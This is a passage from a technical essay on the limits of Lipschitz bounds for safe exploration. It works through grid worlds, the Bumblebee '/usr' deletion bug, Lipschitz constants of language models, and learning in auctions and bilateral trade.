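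Suppose the engineer knows that the plate is somewhere in the last centimetre of the finger's 10-centimetre path. The constant for the first 9 centimetres is then zero, so the finger can cover them in one move. The last centimetre still takes up to 500 trials, a tenth of the original number.

This works only if the learner knows in advance where the steep regions are. Berkenkamp and colleagues could use local constants for their Lyapunov function because they had chosen that function themselves. Gottesman and colleagues show that each jump in the swimmer's value function is at most a tenth of the value at that point, but this local result also relies on knowing the function's structure in advance. The finger's readings don't provide such knowledge, since they are all zero until it touches the glass.

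Misplacing a discontinuity can be worse than having no local information. Parmar and colleagues note that if a physical model puts a discontinuity in the wrong place, a network that corrects the model has to cancel the false jump as well as learn the true one. For a safe learner, the error can be immediately dangerous. If the plate is 8.5 centimetres below the finger, the supposedly safe move of 9 centimetres would push the finger 5 millimetres into the glass, with a force of up to 5,000 newtons.

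## Why discrete environments demand an impossible constant

The steel fingertip needs thousands of tiny steps to reach the glass safely, and a precise enough arm can take them. But a board game, a computer program or a line of text has a smallest possible step.

Every safety function on a finite set of states is Lipschitz, provided no two different states are at distance zero. Dividing the difference in safety by the distance for each pair of different states gives finitely many ratios, and the largest of them is L. The Lipschitz assumption therefore always holds in such an environment, but it rules out no safety function unless it also limits the size of L.

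In many discrete environments, the natural distance between two states is the number of steps between them. L is then the largest change in safety across any single step. States further apart never need a larger constant than neighbours do. If no step changes f by more than 5, for example, three steps can't change it by more than 15, which is still 5 per step.

### What a single edge does to L

A boundary state is a safe state with an unsafe state one step away. Let b be a boundary state and u its unsafe neighbour. Since f(u) is below the threshold h,

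L ≥ f(b) − f(u) > f(b) − h.

The last expression is the margin of b, so every valid bound is larger than the margin of every boundary state.

Suppose the learner has measured f exactly at a safe state s and wants to certify a neighbour. It needs f(s) − L ≥ h, so the margin of s, f(s) − h, must be at least L. Since L exceeds the margin of every boundary state, no boundary state can certify a neighbour, even a safe one. Any other state can do so only if its margin is larger than that of the safest boundary state, which may be at the far end of the map.

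Consider two corridors of six tiles, both with a threshold of 0:

| Corridor | Safety of each tile | L | Tiles certified from the first tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloping | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 | 1 | the next four |
| Level | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 5 | none |

In the level corridor, the learner can't leave its seed, even though every safe tile after the first is safer than its counterpart in the sloping corridor. The bound works in the sloping corridor because safety declines visibly before the edge.

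Even if values decline before the edge, the learner can certify another tile only if its margin is at least as large as the whole drop at the edge. If the last tile of the sloping corridor were worth −10 instead of −1, L would be 10, and the learner couldn't certify any other tile from the first tile's margin of 4.

A better algorithm can't avoid this problem. For an untested state y, the learner's best guarantee is the highest of the lower bounds f(x) − L · d(x, y) from its tests, because some function with constant L agrees with every test and takes exactly this value at y. If the value is below h, the tests and L together can't guarantee that y is safe. Testing more neighbours doesn't help unless one of them has a higher value. In the level corridor, a tile between two tested tiles worth 4 could still be a hole worth −1.

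### A floor with a pit

Suppose a robot explores a tiled warehouse in which each floor tile has a safety value of 1, a pit has a value of −10, and the safety threshold is 0. Stepping from the floor into the pit changes safety by 11, so a valid bound is at least 11. A floor tile is only 1 above the threshold, so a usable bound is at most 1. No bound meets both conditions, so a robot with a valid bound never leaves its seed, even if only one tile in a million is a pit.

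If the user supplies a bound of 1 anyway, the robot certifies all the tiles next to its seed, then all the tiles next to those, and eventually the pit, which it calculates to be worth at least 0.

Thicker ice helped on the frozen pond, but raising the value of the floor tiles doesn't help here because it also raises L. If every floor tile were worth 20, the margin would be 20, but L would be 30.

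The user could also record every value below −0.1 as −0.1, treating all falls as equally bad. This cuts L from 11 to 1.1, which is still above the largest usable bound, 1. Recording the pit as exactly 0 would lower L to 1, but the pit would then meet the threshold and count as safe. No other change to the scale works if it keeps the values in the same order and the same states safe, because the learner needs a state with a larger margin than every boundary state, and such a change can't create one.

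A warning near the pit would help the robot. Suppose the tiles around the pit are still worth 1 but all the others are worth 12, perhaps because the robot's sensor can detect a painted strip around the pit. L is still 11, since safety falls by 11 from the ordinary floor to the strip and by 11 again from the strip to the pit. But the robot can now certify the neighbours of any tile worth 12, so it can explore the whole floor and stop at the strip.

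### When safety is only yes or no

In many discrete environments, the learner finds out only whether a state was safe. Let f be 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one, with a threshold above 0 and at most 1. If there is a boundary state, L is 1. But every safe state has a margin of less than 1, so the learner can't use any state to certify a neighbour.

The only exception is an environment with no boundary state, where the learner can't move from a safe state to an unsafe one. L is then zero among the states it can reach, and the bound certifies all of them at once. For yes-or-no safety, the bound therefore works only where there is no danger, and so no need for it.

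This depends on the safety function as well as the environment. Suppose an account locks after three wrong passwords. If f records only whether the account is open, its values after zero, one, two and three mistakes are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the learner can't certify even one mistake. If f is the number of attempts left, the values are 3, 2, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 1, L is 1 and the fresh account has a margin of 2, so the learner can certify exactly two mistakes. This works because the count falls before the account locks, but only if the learner can see the count, and many login pages show only that the password was wrong.

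### Grids that engineers can refine

SafeMDP and its successors also run on finite sets of states, yet they explore. Their rover maps are grids laid over continuous ground, so an engineer can choose the spacing.

Suppose safety changes by at most 0.1 per metre. To certify the next cell, the rover needs a margin of 0.1 if cells are 1 metre apart, but only 0.01 if they are 10 centimetres apart. It still can't certify anything from a boundary state, but the margins at those states shrink with the spacing, so the rover can get as close to the edge as its measurements allow.

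The same reasoning can be used to check a supplied constant. Murali and colleagues use L = 0.08 on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, where about a sixth of the cells are too steep to be safe. If the constant is valid and neighbouring cells are one unit apart, a safe cell beside an unsafe one must have a margin below 0.08. With their limit of 29 degrees, every such cell must slope at more than about 25 degrees. One 20-degree cell next to a 30-degree cell would show that 0.08 was too low.

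Refining the grid doesn't help if the ground has a sheer drop. Reducing the cell spacing from 1 metre to 10 centimetres raises the warehouse pit's L from 11 to 110 per metre, because the value still falls from 1 to −10 in a single step. A sharp edge in continuous space therefore causes the same problem as a pit on a grid.

### One extra space

A designer cannot choose a finer spacing for program code. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra wrote that a violinist who slightly misplaces a finger plays slightly out of tune, whereas changing one bit in a computer can have drastic consequences. He concluded that computing has "no meaningful metric in which “small” changes and “small” effects go hand in hand".

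For stored numbers, a counting argument supports his claim. Thirty-two bits can represent every whole number from 0 to about 4.3 billion. Flipping at most 32 bits, one at a time, turns the pattern for the lowest number into the pattern for the highest, so at least one flip must change the number by more than 130 million, whatever code assigns numbers to patterns.

A real command shows the same thing. The documentation of ShellCheck, a tool that looks for mistakes in command scripts, gives an example from Bumblebee, a driver for Nvidia graphics on Linux. The installer should have run

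`rm -rf /usr/lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`

which deletes one directory. Instead it contained

`rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`

The extra space splits the path in two, so the command also deletes all of /usr, where Linux keeps most of its installed programs. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* dates the bug to 2011 and quotes a user who had to reinstall Linux. On a Launchpad mailing list (2011), a user who had tried Bumblebee on a test partition also reported losing /usr.

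Suppose a learner measures distance in changed characters, and safety is minus the number of files that a command deletes by mistake. The safety threshold is −10, and /usr holds 100,000 files. The correct command deletes nothing by mistake, so its margin is 10, and the learner can certify a command one character away only if the Lipschitz bound is at most 10 files per character. But adding one space to the correct command can delete all of /usr, so a valid bound must be at least 100,000. The learner can't test a smaller change first, because one character is the smallest change it can make.

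ShellCheck catches this mistake with a rule that warns about deleting system directories. The rule is based on what /usr is for, not on by how many characters the two commands differ.

### Programs that do change gradually

Dijkstra's claim is too broad if it covers the data that programs process. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) shows that many everyday programs are Lipschitz. If each number in a list changes by at most 1, the number at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. If every road on a map with N roads gets a kilometre longer, the shortest route between two towns gets at most N kilometres longer.

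But this fails in their other examples. The length of the shortest route changes gradually, but the route itself can switch after a tiny change in the inputs. They also discuss the knapsack problem, in which a program picks the most valuable set of items that fits a budget. If the only item is worth 100 and costs the entire budget, raising its price by a cent reduces the best total from 100 to zero. A learner that acts on such a program's choices faces a jump even though the inputs are ordinary numbers.

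Chaudhuri and colleagues accept that complete software systems are rarely continuous. Their positive results also depend on a metric that treats lists of different lengths as infinitely far apart, so their result for sorting doesn't limit how much the output can change when someone adds an item. This metric is reasonable for analysing noisy sensor data, but a learner that edits code spends much of its time adding and removing things.

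### Would a better metric help?

One could object that counting steps or characters is a poor way to measure distance, and that a better metric might put the dangerous command far from the harmless one. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* points out that a function's continuity under a metric indicates how well its value at one state extrapolates to others. Turchetta and colleagues assume only that safety is Lipschitz under "some metric".

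Changing the units doesn't achieve this. If each step in the warehouse counts as 11 units instead of 1, L falls from 11 to 1, but the possible drop per step is still 11.

A Lipschitz bound can work if the metric treats some steps as longer than others, but whoever sets those distances has to know which tile is the pit. Suppose all floor tiles are 1 unit apart and the pit is 100 units from each of them. The largest ratio is now 11/100, so L is 0.11 and the certified radius of a floor tile is about 9, which covers the whole floor and excludes the pit.

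In general, if a valid bound L lets a learner certify y from s, then L · d(s, y) is at most the margin of s. The safety value falls by more than that margin between s and any unsafe state u, so L · d(s, u) must be larger than the margin. The learner can therefore certify y from s only if its metric already places y closer to s than every unsafe state.

Sometimes we can define a useful distance without already knowing what is safe. On smooth ground, distance in metres works because physics makes nearby places similar. Wachi and colleagues simulated a laser scanner, which gave their robot features that separated hazards from clear floor. For the Bumblebee command, a programmer could define distance by which files a command affects, but working that out already reveals whether the command is safe, so the Lipschitz bound would be unnecessary.

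### Distances based on what happens next

A bisimulation metric measures how differently two states behave. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. The slightest difference in reward breaks this relation, so researchers replaced it with a distance that grows with the difference. As *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) sets out, the distance between states x and y has to satisfy

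d(x, y) = max over actions a of [ |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ · W(x, a; y, a) ].

Here r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later differences less weight. W is the distance between the next states. If the outcome of an action is random, W is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The definition refers to itself, but starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly leads to a single solution.

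With this metric, the best achievable future reward is Lipschitz with a constant of 1 in every MDP, so the learner doesn't have to estimate L. The difficulty is now in computing the distances, because the formula uses the rewards and transitions of both states, including states the learner has never visited. According to *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012), two states are at distance zero exactly when all their rewards match and their transitions are at distance zero too. To check this, a learner would already have to know the rewards and transitions that it explores to find out.

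Even with full knowledge, the metric may not separate safe states from unsafe ones. Suppose tile A is next to tile B, and B is next to a pit. On either tile, the robot can stay and earn 1. Moving from A to B also earns 1, while moving from B into the pit earns −10. In the pit, every action earns 0 and nothing changes. With γ = 0.9, the distances are as follows:

- B is 10 from the pit, because stepping right earns −10 from B and 0 in the pit, and the robot ends in the pit either way.
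- A is also 10 from the pit. Staying earns 1 more on A than in the pit at every step, which adds up to 10 after discounting.
- A is 20 from B. Stepping right earns 11 more from A than from B, and the resulting states, B and the pit, are 10 apart, which adds 9 after discounting.

A robot can stay on either tile forever and collect rewards worth 10 in total, so the two tiles are equally good. Yet under the metric they are twice as far from each other as from the pit, because the same move has very different results on each tile. If a tile counts as safe when its future reward is at least 5, A has a margin of 5, which is too small to certify B.

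Researchers designed these metrics to simplify models they already have. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) extends them to continuous states and recommends them for approximating MDPs. This is sensible because merging two states that are close together can do only limited damage to a plan.

Discounting also gives too little weight to later dangers. With γ = 0.9, a difference that appears after 50 steps has about 0.5% of its original weight, though a fall is just as bad on the fiftieth step as on the first. Without discounting, the distances can be infinite, and a learner can't certify anything at an infinite distance. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) develops conditions that keep the distances finite, but shows that for one family of metrics they can be infinite even if the robot can get from any state to any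 other.

### Learned embeddings

Engineers could also train a neural network to supply the metric. The network turns each state or piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the learner measures distance between the lists. Texts with related meanings usually end up close together.

Commands with similar meanings can differ in safety. The two Bumblebee commands contain almost the same characters and concern the same driver, so a network trained on ordinary text could easily give them similar embeddings. If the embeddings were identical, the distance between them would be zero while the commands' safety differed. No L would then be valid, and the assumption that was automatically true for distinct points would be false.

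Training the network on labelled examples of safe and unsafe commands could separate the two in the embedding. But the examples have to include the relevant kind of danger. A learner that has tried only safe commands has no such examples, so they must come from earlier accidents or a simulator. The embedding might then generalise well to new commands, but a safety guarantee would still need proof that it places no dangerous command too close to a safe one.

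### What researchers have measured in language models

Language models also have Lipschitz constants, which several groups studied in 2025 and 2026. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) describes the constant as a measure of how sensitive a network's output is to changes in its input features. A language model outputs a list of scores, one for each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

Most current language models are transformers, which use self-attention to decide how strongly each token influences the others. Standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes that with bounded inputs, the constant grows with the square root of the text's length. A text 100 times as long therefore raises the constant about tenfold.

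Theory and measurement agree closely for one small component, the softmax, which turns scores into proportions adding up to 1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its Lipschitz constant is one half. The experimenters ran 100 prompts from each of two datasets through GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B and slightly changed the attention scores. On one dataset, the largest ratio of output change to input change they found was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3.

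The constant of a whole model is much harder to compute. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that, under a standard assumption about computing, no fast method can reliably even approximate it. Researchers usually multiply the constants of the layers instead, which gives a loose bound. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of heavily compressed language models, uses a more practical estimate that doesn't strictly meet the definition of a Lipschitz constant.

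Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, took the opposite approach and kept the bound low during training. Their transformers were small by current standards, with 145 million parameters. A model with a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264.

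That number is a calculated upper bound on the model's sensitivity, not a measurement. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its result to its input, so even a layer whose own calculation has a constant of 1 can double the bound. Thirty such layers would give a bound of about a billion. Newhouse and colleagues changed this step to slow the growth, but could not keep the benefit at high accuracy. On a large batch of text, the largest internal value in their 10^264 model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, which suggests that their model operates far from its worst case.

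Even the bound of 10 gives little information about small edits. Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two texts by the token position where they differ most, and they limit the size of each token's embedding to 1. Any two texts of the same length are therefore at most 2 apart. The bound allows the output to change as much when one word changes drastically as when the whole prompt is rewritten.

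### Certifying text one character at a time

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses a metric that suits text better. The Levenshtein distance is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The paper's networks classify sentences, and the margin is the gap between the correct category's score and the next best score. The certified radius, rounded down, is the number of edits a sentence can undergo without changing the network's answer.

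The table shows one set of results from networks trained in several ways on a dataset of film-review sentences. In this set, always giving the same answer would be right 55.7% of the time.

| Training | Bound per edit | Correct answers | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 129.1 | 87.2% | 0% |
| Weak penalty on the constant | 37.7 | 86.2% | 0% |
| Medium penalty | 8.8 | 81.6% | 0.1% |
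| Strong penalty | 0.1 | 57.5% | 34.1% |
| Constant forced to 1 | 1.0 | 66.6% | 7.2% |

The accurate networks had bounds too large to certify anything. The network with the smallest bound was easy to certify but barely more accurate than always giving the same answer. With other ways of measuring the networks' internal values, the bounds after ordinary training were about 450 and 2,850, still too large to certify anything.

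On a dataset of news articles, the method did better. Networks with a constant of 1 classified 74.8% of texts correctly, and the bound certified 38.8% of texts against any single edit. Checking every possible edit showed that the networks withstood any single edit on 62.07% of texts, so the bound missed more than a third of these. The exhaustive check required running up to 85,686 variants of a single text through the network, while the bound required only one pass.

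This is good evidence that a Lipschitz bound can be useful in a discrete space. It works because the designers control the function, so they can train a network whose score falls gradually over several edits before the answer changes. The same approach wouldn't work for Linux, because they can't retrain it to make deleting files gradual. The method also doesn't cover transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list several obstacles, including the way these models group characters into tokens.

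### A smooth model can still do harm

None of these constants measures how safe an output's consequences are. Suppose a language model is writing a deletion command and always chooses the character with the highest score. After "/usr", it gives a slash a score of 2.01 and a space a score of 2.00. A prompt change that shifts each score by only 0.01 can abruptly switch the choice from the slash to the space, and the computer then deletes /usr.

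Choosing characters at random according to their probabilities makes the chance of a space change gradually with the prompt instead of jumping. The average number of files lost then changes gradually too. But if the wrong command deletes 100,000 files, raising its probability by one percentage point raises the average loss by 1,000 files, and any single run still either deletes them or doesn't.

A low Lipschitz constant doesn't show that a model's usual output is harmless. A model that answered every prompt with the faulty Bumblebee command would have a constant of zero. A bound of 10^264 doesn't show that a model is dangerous either, since its real sensitivity may be far lower. Certifying an untried prompt by its consequences would require a constant for the whole chain from the prompt to the files on the disk, and one extra space can make that constant too large to use.

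## Why markets defeat the bound

Bids and prices also have a smallest step, usually a cent, and a trade either happens or it doesn't. A program that learns to bid or set prices can therefore face the same sudden drops as one that edits commands, even though its choices are ordinary numbers.

### A bid one cent too low

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) reports that most real-world auctions use this rule and that several large online advertising exchanges had recently switched to it.

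Suppose an item is worth $1 to a bidder, and the highest rival bid is $0.60. Bids are in whole cents, and a tie counts as a loss. A winning bid of b dollars earns 1 − b dollars, and a losing bid earns nothing. Taking part in each auction costs the bidder $0.10, so the bidder counts a bid as safe if it earns at least that much. The safe bids run from $0.61 to $0.90.

Bidding 0.61 earns 0.39, and bidding 0.60 earns nothing. The payoff changes by 0.39 when the bid rises by one cent, so the Lipschitz constant L is at least 39. No other pair of bids gives a steeper change, so L is exactly 39.

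| Bid | Payoff | Margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.007 |
| 0.60 | 0 | unsafe | none |

No safe bid can certify a bid one cent away. Even the bid of 0.61, which has the largest margin, cannot do so, because it is a boundary state and boundary states can never certify a neighbour. Allowing bids in tenths of a cent would make things worse, because a bid of 0.601 would earn 0.399 and L would rise to 399.

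A bidder also cannot tell from its payoffs that it is about to lose. If it starts at 0.70 and lowers its bid by a cent at a time, it earns 0.30, then 0.31, and so on up to 0.39, and the slope is exactly 1 every time. If the bidder took 1 as its bound, its first win at 0.70 would seem to certify every bid from 0.50 to 0.90, but the bids from 0.50 to 0.60 would all lose.

The upper part of that range is safe, and the bidder can know this without L, because any bid above a winning bid also wins against the same rivals and costs exactly the difference more. But those higher bids earn less, so the bidder can infer safety from the auction rules only for bids it has no reason to make. Local Lipschitz constants would help only if the bidder already knew roughly where the rival bid was.

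Switching to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the highest rival bid, can remove the need to explore. If the item is worth 1 dollar to the bidder and the highest rival bid is 0.60, the payoff still jumps from 0 to 0.40 as the bid passes 0.60. But bidding the full 1 dollar is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do, so the bidder doesn't need to learn about them. Economists call an auction incentive compatible when bidding the item's true value is always a best choice.

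### Averaging over many auctions

The bound becomes more useful if the rival bid varies and the bidder cares only about its average payoff. A bid b then has an expected payoff of

(1 − b) · P(highest rival bid < b).

Suppose the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.70. The expected payoff no longer jumps, and its steepest slope is 2.5. A bid of 0.70 always wins and earns 0.30, so its margin is still 0.20. The certified radius is now 0.08, so the bound certifies every bid from 0.62 to 0.78.

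The actual average payoff at 0.62 is about 0.23, well above the threshold. But a bid of 0.62 loses 40% of the time and earns nothing when it does. The bound certifies only the average over many auctions, so it doesn't rule out a bad result in any single auction.

L now depends on how tightly the rival bids cluster, as measured by their probability density. In the example the density is 5, so any one-cent interval between 0.50 and 0.70 has a 5% chance of containing the rival bid. If all the rival bids fell between 0.60 and 0.61, the density would be 100 and L would be about 40, no better than for the single auction. The bidder therefore needs an upper limit on the density, which is as hard to learn from a few safe bids as L itself.

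### One price for a buyer and a seller

Economists have studied this kind of averaging closely in bilateral trade, where a platform brings together one seller and one buyer. The seller has a lowest acceptable price S, and the buyer has a highest acceptable price B, both between 0 and 1. The platform posts a single price p without knowing S or B, and the trade happens if S ≤ p ≤ B. The gain from trade is B − S if the trade happens and zero otherwise. *Bilateral Trade* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) gives ride-sharing as an example, with drivers as sellers and riders as buyers.

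For a single pair, the gain is discontinuous in the price. If S is 0.40 and B is 0.70, every price from 0.40 to 0.70 yields a gain of 0.30, but a price of 0.71 yields nothing.

Over many pairs, the expected gain can be Lipschitz. Suppose the platform raises its price from 0.50 to 0.51. This changes the outcome for only two groups of pairs:

- Some pairs stop trading, because the seller would accept 0.50 but the buyer's limit is between 0.50 and 0.51.
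- Other pairs start trading, because the buyer would pay 0.51 and the seller's limit is between 0.50 and 0.51.

On a square chart of S against B, these groups occupy two thin rectangles with a total area of 0.0099. If the joint density of S and B is at most M, a pair falls into one of them with probability at most 0.0099M. No trade can gain more than 1, so the expected gain changes by less than 0.01M, and M is a valid Lipschitz bound. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues first proved a bound of 4M. *Repeated Bilateral Trade Against a Smoothed Adversary* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2023) later removed the factor of 4 using the argument above.

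The bound can still be far too large. If sellers' limits are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5 and buyers' limits between 0.5 and 0.6, M is 100, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1.5. A platform that relied on M would certify a radius 67 times smaller than the true constant allows.

### What the platform can learn

The theorems about this problem concern regret, not safety. Regret is how much less the platform gains in total than it would expect to gain from the best single price. If regret after T rounds grows like T^(2/3), the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but if it grows like T, the average loss stays about the same however long the platform learns.

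The growth rate depends on what the platform observes and how the pairs arise. In the table, "fixed distribution" means every pair comes independently from the same joint distribution.

| What the platform sees after each round | Assumptions | Regret grows like |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits, S and B | Fixed distribution | √T |
| Whether each trader accepted | Fixed distribution, S and B independent, bounded density | T^(2/3) |
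| Whether each trader accepted | Fixed distribution, bounded density | T |
| Whether each trader accepted | Fixed distribution, S and B independent | T |
| Both limits, S and B | None | T |

These are worst-case rates, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on them. The √T result doesn't need a density bound, but its proven constant is about 1.14 million. Since no round can lose more than 1, the guarantee is trivial until the platform has handled over a trillion pairs. If a conjecture in statistics is true, the constant falls below 11.

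The T^(2/3) algorithm, Scouting Bandits, has to learn without ever seeing what a trade was worth. If both traders accept a price of 0.50, the gain could be 1 or almost nothing. The algorithm therefore splits the gain into the buyer's part, B − p, and the seller's part, p − S. The buyer's part equals the chance that a random price U between 0 and 1 falls between p and B. If S and B are independent, the expected gain at price p is

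P(S ≤ p) · P(p ≤ U ≤ B) + P(p ≤ B) · P(S ≤ U ≤ p).

The platform first posts random prices for about T^(2/3) rounds to estimate the two probabilities involving U for every price at once. It then chooses among about T^(1/3) evenly spaced prices and learns how often traders accept each one. Because the density is bounded, one of these prices is nearly as good as the best price overall.

This method keeps regret low, but it is not safe. In a million rounds, the algorithm posts 10,000 random prices, and many of them prevent trades that another price would have allowed. The regret bound only adds up these losses. If a lost trade were a safety violation, the platform would probably commit one within the first few rounds.

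The algorithm can also run without knowing M. It uses the same number of prices whatever M is, and a larger M only increases the regret. If the platform knew M, it could choose the number of prices accordingly and reduce the factor M in the regret bound to its cube root. For M = 1,000, the factor would be 10 instead of 1,000. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that M is "unknown in general". The algorithm can achieve low regret as long as some finite M exists, but a safe learner needs to know the value of M before it can calculate a certified radius.

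### A peak that no search can hit

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show why the density bound matters by constructing a market with a hidden best price x near 0.5. The seller's limit is either 0 or x, and the buyer's limit is either x or 1. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Gain | Prices at which they trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | all |
| 0 | x | x | x or lower |
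| x | 1 | 1 − x | x or higher |
| x | x | 0 | x only |

At a price of exactly x, every pair trades and the average gain is 0.5. The pairs in the third row don't trade at any lower price, and those in the second row don't trade at any higher price. The average gain at any other price is therefore about 0.375, so the platform loses about 0.125 per round compared with pricing at x.

If the platform's price is below x, the seller refuses half the time, and if it is above x, the buyer does, so each refusal shows whether to raise or lower the price. The platform can halve the remaining range after each refusal and locate x to within a millionth after about 20 of them. It still loses 0.125 per round, because a price a millionth away from x is no better than one much further away.

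No density bound holds here because a quarter of all pairs are at a single point. If the limits were spread over a band one cent wide, the peak would also have some width, and the platform could find a price on it.

The construction depends on prices having no smallest step. If limits and prices were in whole cents, about seven refusals would find x exactly. The construction therefore proves that regret can be linear without a density bound, but it doesn't show that ordinary markets are this hard. Still, limits commonly cluster on round numbers. If many sellers have a limit of exactly 20 dollars, M is infinite and the expected gain can jump at that price.

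### A finite constant is not enough

A density bound doesn't help if the platform can't tell which price is better. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show this with two markets in which the buyer's highest acceptable price and the seller's lowest are correlated. In the first market, a buyer and seller pair is equally likely to come from any of three groups, whose average gains from trade are 3/8, 5/8 and 1/8. A price of 3/8 lets the first two groups trade and yields an average gain of 1/3. No price above 1/2 yields more than 1/4.

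The second market is the mirror image of the first, so its best price is 5/8. Traders accept each price equally often in both markets, so the platform can't tell the markets apart. It can only guess which price to use, and in one of the markets it loses at least 1/24 per round on average. This happens even though the expected gain is Lipschitz in both markets, with M about 21 in each. Unlike the platform, the learner in the robotics examples could measure the quantity that L described.

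Posting two prices avoids this problem. The platform offers the seller a price, asks the buyer for a higher one, and keeps the difference. By varying the buyer's price at random, it can learn how much buyers would pay in the rounds when the seller accepts. However, some pairs who could have traded at a single price now don't. With a density bound, regret grows like T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, even without independence.

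Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2023) extend this result to markets whose distribution changes from round to round, as long as no distribution is too concentrated. If the algorithm posts a single price and sees only the traders' answers, its regret grows linearly, even if the buyer and seller are independent in every round. If it posts two prices, its regret again grows like T^(3/4), and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better.

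### Changing what counts as a good outcome

Whether a platform needs a density bound also depends on its goal. *From Fairness to Efficiency in Repeated Bilateral Trade* (Bachoc, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) studies platforms whose goal includes how evenly the two traders share the gain. The score for a trade is an average of the seller's gain, p − S, and the buyer's gain, B − p. A number λ sets the type of average. λ = 1 gives the ordinary average, λ = 0 gives the geometric mean, and as λ falls towards minus infinity the score approaches the smaller of the two gains.

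For every λ with 0 < λ ≤ 1, regret can be linear without a density bound, even if the traders are independent. With bounded densities, regret grows like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Earlier work showed that for λ ≤ 0, the platform does not need a density bound if the traders are independent.

The jump at the edge of a trade probably explains this change at zero. When the seller's limit is 0.40 and the buyer's is 0.70, a price of 0.70 gives the seller the whole gain of 0.30, so the ordinary average of the two gains is 0.15. At 0.71 there is no trade, and the average drops to zero. The smaller of the two gains doesn't jump, because it is already zero at 0.70. It is highest at a price of 0.55 and falls with a slope of 1 on either side.

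A platform that scored trades by the smaller gain would therefore have a valid L of 1 for every possible pair, without assuming anything about the market. None of the other market examples here has a Lipschitz constant this easy to obtain. Safe learning would still not be easy, because the platform never sees the traders' gains and each new pair has different limits, so a good price for one pair does not certify any price for the next.

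Some of these algorithms need the density bound as an input. For λ between 0 and 1/2, the algorithm of Bachoc and colleagues uses it to decide how long to explore and which prices to discard. The algorithm also uses a very large constant, which they did not try to reduce. With λ = 1/4 and the lowest possible density bound, 1, the guarantee requires well over 100 trillion rounds. The theorem shows what is possible in principle, but no platform could rely on this guarantee.

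*Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a platform that wants to maximise its own profit and chooses a rule for which pairs trade and what each trader pays. The traders report their limits truthfully because the allowed rules give them no reason to lie. If the joint densities of these limits are bounded, expected profit changes gradually as the rule changes, and regret over T rounds grows like √T up to logarithmic factors, even if the distribution differs from round to round. For arbitrary sequences of pairs, regret can grow linearly.

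This algorithm's computing time grows like e^(√T), which is about 10^43 for T = 10,000 rounds. Di Gregorio and colleagues leave finding a faster method as an open problem. Their result again concerns total profit, so the platform may still lose the profit on any particular pair.

### Jumps that are spread out

Density bounds work because they prevent too many jumps from falling in the same place. Balcan, Dick and Vitercik (2018), in *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization*, turn this into a general condition. They mainly study how to tune programs, such as one that packs a knapsack by ranking items. A tiny change to the ranking formula can reorder the items and abruptly change the total value packed. They also apply the condition to auctions and pricing.

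Each payoff function must be piecewise Lipschitz, meaning that it changes gradually within each of several regions but may jump where two regions meet. A collection of T such functions is (w, k)-dispersed if no ball of radius w contains jumps from more than k of them. For one-dimensional choices such as bids, the ball is an interval of width 2w.

Suppose the bidder takes part in 10,000 auctions, each for an item worth 1 dollar, and its payoff function in each auction has one jump, at the highest rival bid, and a slope of at most 1 elsewhere. Suppose no two-cent interval contains more than 400 of these rival bids. If the bidder moves one cent away from the best fixed bid, it loses at most 1 dollar in each of up to 400 auctions and at most one cent in each of the others. The total loss is less than 500 dollars, or 5 cents per auction. The bidder can therefore choose from about 50 bids, spaced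 two cents apart, and still do nearly as well as the best fixed bid.

In general, if payoffs lie between 0 and H, moving a distance of w from the best choice costs at most

H · k + T · L · w

in total, where L is the Lipschitz constant within the regions. Balcan and colleagues use this to prove that a learner with one number to choose, who sees only its own payoffs, can keep regret to about T^(2/3) if the jumps are spread out enough. That is the same growth rate as for payoffs without any jumps. For regret, well-spread jumps therefore cost surprisingly little.

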